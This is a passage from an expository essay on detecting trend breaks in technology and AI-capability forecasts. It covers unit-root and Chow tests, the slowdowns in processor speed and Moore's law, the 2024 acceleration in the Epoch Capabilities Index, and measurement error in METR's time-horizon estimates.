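The observations for years 9 and 10 lie below both bands. Those for years 11 and 12 are still below the line's band but within the random walk's. If the index follows a random walk, it had one very bad year, when it fell by 2 points instead of rising by 4, followed by ordinary changes of 2, 4 and 6.

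### Unit-root tests

Economists developed unit-root tests to tell the two kinds of series apart. The best known is the Dickey–Fuller test, which regresses each value on the previous one and on a time trend. Its null hypothesis is that the coefficient on the previous value equals 1 (the "unit root"), which means that shocks never fade entirely. The test statistic is the estimated coefficient minus 1, divided by its standard error. It doesn't follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the analyst needs special tables. Rejecting the null at the 10% level in a large sample requires a statistic below −3.12.

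These tests have low power. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, tested 40 years of quarterly data on American output per person and got a statistic of −2.98, so he couldn't reject the unit root. He then fitted a trend-stationary model and a unit-root model to the data and simulated 10,000 series from each. In the trend-stationary model, 85% of a shock had disappeared after five years. In the unit-root model, the shock permanently changed output by about 1.6 times its original size. Yet the unit-root model gave a statistic of −2.98 or lower in 15% of simulations, and the trend-stationary model gave one of −2.98 or higher in 22%. The data were compatible with both models, although the models made completely different forecasts of a recovery.

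*Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* disputes this pessimism, arguing that the tests can be informative when the data span enough years. Technology forecasters rarely have data that long. Their series often contain 15 or 20 annual values, and most AI series cover even fewer years.

More data don't help a unit-root test if the trend has broken. When a series scatters around a line that bends once, the values after the bend move away from any single straight line and don't come back, much as they would after a permanent shock. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that standard tests then fail to reject the unit root however long the series is. He reanalysed 14 American economic series, most of which earlier researchers had taken for random walks. After allowing for a level shift at the crash of 1929, he rejected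 the unit root in 11 of them. He also rejected it for quarterly output after the Second World War, after allowing for a change of slope at the oil shock of 1973.

Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the break dates as known in advance. An analyst who picks a date because the series visibly changes there needs a stricter threshold, as climate researchers did when they picked the start of the pause. Nelson and Murray (1997) described the opposite mistake in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*. They found that disturbances lasting a single period can make a random walk look trend-stationary, with permanent shifts in trend that never happened. Analysts therefore need to know the noise process to test for a break, but they can't identify that process without knowing about the breaks.

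### A backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond made up for the shortage of data by pooling many technologies. They assumed that all of them follow the same kind of random walk, each with its own μ and σ. Dividing each forecast error by the estimated σ makes the errors comparable, so they could test one formula on thousands of forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household appliances and foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.02 a year for American milk, 0.10 for solar panels and 0.50 for transistors, so transistors became about 39% cheaper every year. For each technology, they pretended to be at some past date, estimated the drift and σ from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391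 forecasts, many of which overlapped, so their errors weren't independent. To allow for this, they applied the same procedure to simulated datasets of the same size.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess with correlated shocks:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

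Here vₜ is a new shock, and a share θ of it carries over into the next year's change. Bad years therefore tend to follow one another, and the shocks cancel out less. With θ = 0.63, which makes the correlation between consecutive changes 0.45, the simulations reproduced the real errors well. In the example with m = 10 and τ = 5, the forecast-error variance rises from 7.5 to about 12.7 times the variance of a yearly change, which widens the band by 30%.

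Whether shocks are assumed to be independent matters most for unlikely outcomes. Using 33 years of changes, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. With independent shocks, the same calculation gives about 1%. Solar panels had a σ of 0.15, partly because their prices had departed widely from the trend in the early 2000s. Under either assumption, prices could have stayed flat for five years without leaving the 95% band.

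The θ value of 0.63 is the least secure part of the model, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was about 0.25, and simulations with that value fitted significantly worse. Short series give poor estimates of θ, which may account for the gap, but some of the excess error may also come from trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data, which they didn't model separately. If those breaks inflated the errors, they also raised the fitted θ. This helps in forecasting, since future technologies will have breaks too, but it makes breaks harder to detect, because the band is already wide enough to include a typical one.

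Their choice of technologies also makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They kept a technology only if its cost fell significantly over the full record, including the years that the backtest treats as unknown. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose, and may have excluded technologies whose progress stopped halfway through the record. Even with this selection, costs tended to fall less than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few series were long enough to check this.

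Even so, the backtest is evidence that trends usually persist. Forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the main test's maximum of 16 yearly changes. If drifts had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Anyone who fits a new line to the last few observations after every surprise loses the accuracy gained from older data.

Wright's law predicts cost from production data, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that this rule forecast only slightly better than the random walk, and that the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

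Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. For the fastest ones, σ is about 0.8 times the average yearly improvement in Farmer and Lafond's fitted relation. If the improvement rate halves, the gap between forecast and outcome grows each year by half a year's normal progress. Because the accumulated noise also grows, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 10 years, even if the forecaster knew the old rate exactly. With correlated shocks, this takes about 19 years.

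### The end of rapid growth in single-processor speed

Hardly anyone disputes that the growth of single-processor performance slowed in the early 2000s. Course slides from Simon Fraser University chart performance on a standard set of test programs, relative to a computer from 1978. The slope ratios in the table compare each period's logarithmic growth rate with the rate before the break.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Slope ratio |
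|---|---|---|---|
| Until about 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 1 |
| After about 2003 | 23% | 3.3 years | 0.49 |
| From 2011 | 12% | 6.1 years | 0.27 |
| Latest years charted | 3–4% | 18–23 years | 0.07–0.09 |

The physical cause was heat. A chip's power use is roughly f × C × V², where f is the clock frequency (cycles per second), C is the capacitance that the circuits switch, and V is the supply voltage. In the 1970s the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out how to make transistors smaller without overheating the chip. If designers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage by 30%, the capacitance also falls by 30% and the transistors can switch 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 49% as much power (1.43 × 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.49) and takes up 49% as much area (0.7² = 0.49), so the power per unit area stays the same.

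As Horowitz (2014) explains, chipmakers didn't lower the voltage as fast as Dennard's rule required, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows the rule, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and the heat per unit area doubles with every generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the constraint on single-processor performance. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) adds that designers had reached the limits of running several instructions from one program at once.

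According to a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, Shekhar Borkar warned in 1999 that rising clock speeds were pushing power density past manageable limits. Intel still introduced a processor design in 2000 built for ever higher clock speeds. By 2003 the growth in its clock speeds had visibly flattened. Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) places the turning point in May 2004, when Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to focus on chips with several processors, or cores. Later that year, Herb Sutter warned programmers in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that some software would stop getting much faster every year.

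The industry recognized the break within about a year. Performance figures alone would hardly have justified that conclusion so soon. If shocks were independent and noise was as low relative to the trend as it is in transistor prices, halving the growth rate would have produced a gap of two standard errors after about four years. With the noise typical of other fast-improving technologies, it would have taken about ten years. Engineers could act sooner because they understood the mechanism and had run into the power limit in their own designs.

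It took much longer to establish the new growth rate, and in 2012 Preshing still found it hard to get an answer. He cited Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who had predicted 19% a year and later said the figure was closer to 5%. The benchmark chart, however, shows 23% up to 2011. The new rate didn't last either. A forecaster who had dated the break correctly and projected 23% a year from 2011 would have expected performance to grow nearly eightfold in a decade, but growth of 12% a year would only triple it.

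### Disputes over transistor density

Moore's law usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip, not its speed. According to New Electronics' *A question of scale*, Gordon Moore of Intel settled on a doubling every two years in a 1975 speech. Horowitz found that transistors kept growing exponentially in number and shrinking at a steady rate, while power density did not go as planned. The slower growth in processor speed was therefore not in itself a break in Moore's law.

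Experts disagree about when the transistor trend broke, and some deny that it has broken. *A Century of Moore's Law*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, dates a bend to about 2005. According to the article, chipmakers then relied on larger chips until chip size reached a practical limit around 2020. A slowdown in 2005 may therefore appear in transistors per square millimetre but not in transistors per chip.

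The names of chip generations don't help in testing whether Moore's law has broken. Each generation, or "node", once took its name from the size of a real feature in nanometres, and a 30% reduction in that size doubled the density. *The Node Is Nonsense* says names and dimensions began to diverge in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers started shrinking the transistor's gate faster than its other parts. The 130-nanometre generation, for example, had 70-nanometre gates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* describes later 14- and 16-nanometre chips that were no denser than the 20-nanometre chips before them, so a trend line drawn through the names would have shown normal progress even though density had not increased. The article leaves open whether this was a "temporary hiccup".

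A commentary in TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess* calls for a standard measure of density. One candidate is the spacing between gates multiplied by the spacing between wires, but the commentary notes that this doesn't account for how designers arrange transistors into logic circuits. In a paper reported by New Electronics, the Stanford engineer Philip Wong and colleagues argue that Moore's law still holds if analysts consider the effective density of each generation and not just how far transistors shrink. Effective density may be more useful to people who buy computing power. But if analysts adopt it because progress on the old measure has slowed, they are choosing the test after seeing the data, so the result can't confirm the original projection.

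The industry's own roadmap also slipped. Slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis compare the gate-length projections in its 2005 to 2013 editions. The projected dates moved back by three years and then by five. A single delay is compatible with a level shift, but if delays keep accumulating, the slope has fallen.

Executives in the industry disagree too. EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, had long insisted that it was "alive and well" but later conceded that a doubling now took about three years. At that pace, the number of transistors grows 16-fold in 12 years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every two years. Intel's web page *Moore's Law* nonetheless claims that the pace continues through new materials and advanced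 packaging, which combines several pieces of silicon in one product.

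## The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-documented candidate for a trend break in AI capabilities is an acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. When they fitted two lines to the scores of frontier models, scores rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. They found that date by searching the data, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a break, as it did for the supposed pause in warming.

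### Testing one date or all of them

The usual test for a known date is Chow's, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the squared residuals:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. A large F means the improvement in fit is greater than two extra coefficients would be expected to produce by chance.

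For the invented index with a break at year 9, S₁ is 43.6 and S₂ is 12, so F is 10.5. Without a break, F would exceed 4.5 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the single line. But the index grew by 4 points a year both before and after year 9. Chow's test detects level shifts as well as slope changes, so a significant F doesn't establish a trend break.

If the date of the break is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every candidate date and take the largest, as Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. The largest of many F values will often be high even if the trend never broke. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

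Donald Andrews worked out the appropriate thresholds in 1993. In a large sample, with two coefficients free to change and the first and last 15% of dates excluded, the largest F has to exceed about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a date fixed beforehand. The analyst excludes the ends because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. Andrews's thresholds don't strictly apply to trend lines and are too low for short series. A safer method, similar to the one Risbey and colleagues used, is to run the same search on many simulated series without a break and count how often the largest F reaches the observed value.

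Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, an algorithm finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared residuals, subject to a minimum length for each segment. The analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit significantly. This method needs a long series, and even one break is hard to establish with about 20 frontier models.

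The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares fits without a significance test:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

S is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. The analyst chooses the fit with the lowest BIC, so each added parameter has to reduce the first term by at least ln n. The analyst can't set a false alarm rate for BIC in advance. BIC can also favour too many breaks, because a freely chosen break date can fit noise in more ways than an ordinary coefficient can.

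### A rule based on the slope ratio

The index itself comes from a model of how benchmark scores arise:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is an AI model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The parameter α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They didn't use release dates in the estimates, so the method doesn't impose a trend over time.

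To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier series, estimating the breakpoint's date from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the breakpoint was more than twice the slope before it. They tested this rule on artificial data in which growth sped up by a factor of two, four or eight. With moderate noise, and with all new models on the faster path, the rule detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection 4.1 times slower on average.

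The size of the acceleration made little difference to the speed of detection, although an eightfold change should be much easier to see than a doubling. This is probably because noise causes many of the early flags. In artificial data with no acceleration, the rule still flagged an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. The rule uses the ratio of the two slopes, which doesn't reflect how uncertain they are. If the last few models happen to lie on a steep line, the rule can place a breakpoint just before them and report a doubling.

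In the real data, the slope was 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. On the ECI's present scale, these are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold, so the rule didn't flag the acceleration.

### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flag reflects a real break:

P(break | flag) = power × prior / [power × prior + false alarm rate × (1 − prior)]

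Suppose the prior probability of a break, before anyone looks at the data, is 20%, and the rule detects 90% of real breaks. The 90% is an assumption, not a result from the paper. With a false alarm rate of 38%, the probability of a break after a flag is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.304), or 37%, so a break is still less likely than not. That probability would be 62% at the lowest false alarm rate in the simulations and 29% at the highest.

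Without a flag, the same assumptions give a probability of only 4%. The real data get this figure because their ratio of 1.95 is below the threshold of 2, but a ratio of 2.05 would give 37%. The 4% can't be right, because the evidence is almost the same in both cases. A hard threshold discards most of the information in an estimate, so a probability near the threshold should be calculated from the estimate and its uncertainty. Ho and colleagues call their method *ad hoc* and recommend it only for finding possible accelerations that deserve a closer look. They suggest that methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing would be more reliable.

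### Chow's test on the index itself

Epoch AI publishes the scores and release dates needed for such a test. As of September 2026, its table contains 18 models that set a record on the index between March 2023 and June 2026, starting with GPT-4 and ending with Claude Fable 5. Least squares gives these results, with the breakpoint counted as a parameter in the BIC:

| Fit to the 18 records | Best breakpoint | Sum of squared residuals | BIC |
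|---|---|---|---|
| One line | none | 167 | 46 |
| Two lines that meet | February 2024 or earlier | 31 | 21 |
| Two lines with a jump allowed | September 2024 | 19 | 16 |

These 18 scores clearly do not scatter around one straight line. The largest F, for a break in September 2024, is over 50. Even if autocorrelation tripled the true variance, F would be about 18, still far above the threshold.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. In the fit that allows a jump, the index rises by 2.3 points a year before that month, jumps by about 8 points, and then rises by 14.2 points a year. So the change is partly a level shift, equal to about seven months of growth at the new rate. If the two lines have to meet, the steeper one must start earlier to reach the higher level in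 time. This may be why Ho and colleagues' breakpoint comes several months before the first reasoning model. A jump in September is the simpler explanation and has the lower BIC.

The new slope is fairly secure, since it comes from 13 records over 21 months and has a standard error of 0.6 points a year by the ordinary formula. The old slope comes from only five records, and four of them fall between late February and June 2024 because no model beat GPT-4 on the index for almost a year. GPT-4 is alone at the early end of the line, so it largely determines the slope. Without it, the old slope would be 11.5 points a year and the F statistic for September 2024 would drop to 7.2. The old slope is also sensitive to measurement error in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Raising that score from 121 to 130, with the other scores held fixed, lowers the old slope from 6.9 to −1.0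 points a year.

GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models, so a trend line that starts there rises slowly, much like a temperature trend that starts in the unusually hot year of 1998. When Ho and colleagues extended their data back to 2019, the slope ratio fell from 1.95 to about 1.7, with the break in mid-2024. They trust this result less because only a handful of models from before 2023 have enough scores. Epoch AI compares the 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. Analysts agree fairly closely on how fast the index has grown since 2024, but the size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier rate, which is much less certain.

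### How records and release dates affect the residuals

These calculations assume that the records are independent observations with the same error, but neither assumption holds for a frontier series. The series excludes models that didn't set a record, so the residuals understate how much new models vary.

Record scores also tend to be too high. Among several models of similar ability, the one with the largest upward measurement error is most likely to set the record. The next model then has to beat an inflated score, which makes the series look flat for longer. Claude 3 Opus, the first model to pass GPT-4, did so by 0.3 points, although the 90% intervals for the two scores are 7 and 9 points wide. If it had scored slightly lower, GPT-4 Turbo would have set the next record six weeks later.

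Errors in different models' scores can also be correlated, because models share benchmarks and Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the score of every model tested on it. The 13 reasoning records typically lie 1.2 points from their line, which is no more than measurement error alone would produce and leaves almost no room for real differences between releases. This close fit is probably due partly to shared errors and the omission of weaker models, so the standard error of 0.6 is likely too small.

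Releases are also unevenly spaced, whereas the autocorrelation formulas for yearly temperatures assume equal gaps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 came out 16 days apart in 2025, while the first two records in the table are 352 days apart. If shocks fade with time, the correlation between neighbouring residuals should depend on the gap between releases. Least squares also gives every release the same weight, so a month with three small records counts three times as much as a month with one. A company can therefore change the fit by releasing a large improvement in several steps.

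### Comparing curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves, fitted to the data available at some past date, would have predicted later scores. It covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

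For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves. The first was a single straight line, which represents constant progress. The second had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed both a jump and a change in slope. The third was either a single line or a line with one bend, whichever had the better BIC. The other five accelerate smoothly: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

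The researchers tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from all later scores. They then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a horizon they had chosen beforehand. A curve with too many parameters may fit past data closely but forecast badly, so this procedure penalizes overfitting without a formula such as BIC.

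The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, partly to deal with the problems of a frontier series. The first used record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not these set a record. The third and fourth turned the records into daily series, either by keeping the best score until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line method prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same with all four.

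Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then progressed two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that a single straight line forecasts poorly, but weaker evidence for an abrupt break rather than a gradual acceleration. The two-line fit projects steady growth, while the smooth curves project growth that keeps getting faster.

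For WeirdML, a single line with no break gave the best forecasts. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the test had limited power to detect a break, because the series has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a general acceleration.

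The researchers used cross-validation to check the rankings. They left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and saw whether a different curve ranked first. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, and it produces no P value or false alarm rate. It also can't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves. The researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, so they included a curve that treats them separately. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include it.

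Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, at about the same time as they began to use more computation per answer. The two-line fit can't show which of these changes raised the slope.

### Uncertainty about the breakpoint

A confidence interval for the new slope is too narrow if the analyst picks the breakpoint from the data and then treats it as known. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how to avoid this. Its benchmark measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems. The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the computation the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much computation as the expert.

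Jaffe and Sherburn searched all release dates for the largest Chow statistic. The best breakpoint (P below 0.001) was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap of 1,000 draws. In each draw, they picked eight tasks at random with replacement, picked runs within each task, recalculated every model's multiplier, and searched for the breakpoint again.

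The search returned 11 December in 48% of the draws and the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. When the date was re-chosen in each draw, the 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date at 11 December narrowed the interval by about a quarter, to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The upper end of the wider interval, 5.0 months, is still below the lower end of the interval for the earlier period, 6.6 months, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the exact date.

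The same runs gave a different result on a second measure, the final score relative to the expert's, regardless of computation. The largest F was 7.2, again in December 2025, but its bootstrap P value was 0.12. With 17 frontier models in the fit, an F of 7.2 would have had a P value of about 0.01 if somebody had named the date beforehand, so searching for the date changes the result from significant to inconclusive. When GPT-4 is left out, the ECI's September 2024 break also has an F of 7.2, from a fit with 17 models. The 0.12 doesn't carry over exactly to another series, but it is a reason for caution about calling that break significant.

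The two measures in *TasteVal* rank the frontier models similarly, but only the compute multiplier shows a clear break. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about tenfold and the relative score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the relative score only 1.6-fold. A given gain in score now corresponds to a much larger reduction in computation. Whether progress accelerated depends on which quantity matters to the forecaster. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the multiplier because it fits directly into models of how AI speeds up research.

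### A possible shared measurement artefact

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all show an acceleration in 2024. A change in the tests could produce the same bend in all three even if the underlying abilities had improved at a constant rate, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

The choice of benchmarks could make the ECI rise faster without any faster progress in the underlying skills. Of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 17 date from before April 2024 and 22 from that month or later. Many of the newer ones test coding, mathematics or multi-step tasks, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose that reasoning skills improve by a constant 12 points a year and other skills by a constant 4. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 20% will grow by 5.6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight to 80%, it will grow by 10.4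 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. The ECI isn't a simple weighted average, but new benchmarks can shift it toward reasoning in a similar way.

METR's task suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, which could have a comparable effect. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. The same improvement would add only five percentage points on a single-step task. As models move from the short tasks to the long ones, steady progress can look faster.

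Statistical fitting can't fully rule this out. The parameter α lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others, but the index still assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. If the curves differ in shape, the data can show which models are better but not by how much, and a slope ratio depends on the size of those differences. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about equally well, so the data don't show which shape is right.

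Two checks by Ho and colleagues support the index. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the overall growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits. Models also scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers had reported results than on other benchmarks, but that is about a fifth of a year's progress and wasn't statistically significant. These checks make it unlikely that a few benchmarks, or training aimed at well-known ones, explain the whole rise. But random omission leaves the mix of old and new benchmarks roughly the same, so it can't detect a change in that mix.

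WeirdML's straight line is consistent with both explanations. WeirdML is a single test whose content didn't shift towards reasoning in 2024, so we would expect it to show no acceleration if the index's acceleration were an artefact of such a shift. We would also expect a straight line if reasoning models really did speed up progress, but mainly on tasks that developers train for. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

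The index's tilt toward reasoning may be appropriate. If difficult work in general depends more on reasoning than easy work does, an index should give reasoning more weight as models improve. The acceleration would then be real for anyone who cares about difficult work, even if no single skill improved faster than before.

A more direct check would estimate each model's score only from benchmarks published before its release, then search again for a breakpoint. If the slope ratio fell to near 1, the acceleration would be largely an artefact. If the ratio stayed close to its present value, an artefact would be less plausible, though this wouldn't show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability.

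## METR's time-horizon trend and its rival curves

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the working time of a skilled person. But METR has to estimate it from a list of passes and failures, so every point on the chart has its own error. These errors are correlated across models because METR gives them all the same tasks.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR works in two stages. It first fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

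ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a human needs for it, α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the 50% horizon is α/β. At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β)

In the second stage, METR regresses the logarithms of the horizons on release date to get the doubling time.

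METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to figures that the forum user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. These estimates imply a β of about 0.57. The curve is shallow, so doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate only from 50% to 36%, and small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If GPT-5 had succeeded on 55% of 137-minute tasks, with the same β, its 50% horizon would have been 28% longer.

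Running a model more often on the same tasks reduces this error very little. METR runs each model six times per task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, the correlation between two runs of the same task is 2/3, and six runs give as much information as 1.4 independent ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. All runs of a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of distinct tasks. METR has 228, but they belong to 79 families of similar tasks, so they give less information than 228 unrelated tasks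 would.

### Errors that models share

The human times contain errors too. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. In January 2026, METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

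An error in a task's human time affects every model that attempts the task. Suppose the errors in k models' horizons each have variance v, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.6v for five models and 0.51v for fifty. It never falls below 0.5v, so adding models hardly helps after the first few. Only new tasks or more accurate estimates of human completion times can reduce the shared part.

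The effect on a trend test depends on how the shared error varies with task length. METR thinks its task times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone doing similar work in their own job. If every time is too long by the same factor, so are the horizons, and the doubling time is unaffected. An error confined to long tasks changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose the true horizon doubles five times in 20 months, from 5 minutes to 160. If the times for the longest tasks are twice what they should be, the measured horizon doubles six times, and the doubling time appears to be 3.3 months instead of 4.

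This would not show up in the residuals. The models would still lie close to a straight, though steeper, line, and a standard error computed from the residuals would be too small. METR's bootstrap redraws task families, tasks and runs, so its interval for the doubling time reflects much of the shared error. It can't detect a bias that affects the whole pool of long tasks, because every redrawn set comes from that pool.

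Shared errors make it easier to tell which of two models is better. If a task is unusually hard for its length, it lowers both models' horizons, and the error partly cancels in the comparison. So two models can have widely overlapping confidence intervals even when one clearly did better on the same tasks.

### Doubling times for three start dates

METR's January 2026 update gave doubling times for three starting years, on both the original task suite (TH1) and the enlarged one (TH1.1). The last column, calculated from these doubling times, shows what a five-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, would grow to in one year.

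| Models since | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) | Five hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 87 hours |

The 196-day doubling time on TH1.1 comes from a series that combines new estimates with old ones, because METR didn't test models from before 2023 on the new tasks. METR gave no interval for the doubling times since 2024, which are based on the fewest models. The three windows also overlap, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence for an acceleration. Much of the result depends on the start date, as it did with the pause in warming.

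The choice of tasks also mattered. On TH1, the interval for growth since 2023 included the long-run doubling time of 196 days, so an analyst would have found no significant acceleration. On TH1.1, the interval excludes it. The models were the same, but the estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Between these two models alone, the doubling time drops from 159 days to 109.

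METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old interval, but points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had much less effect.

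On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients from becoming too large. Too strong a penalty on β flattens the logistic curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days, which is small compared with the effect of changing the tasks.

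### A test suite near its ceiling

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to estimate it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to rule out long horizons. Short horizons would have produced failures that METR didn't see.

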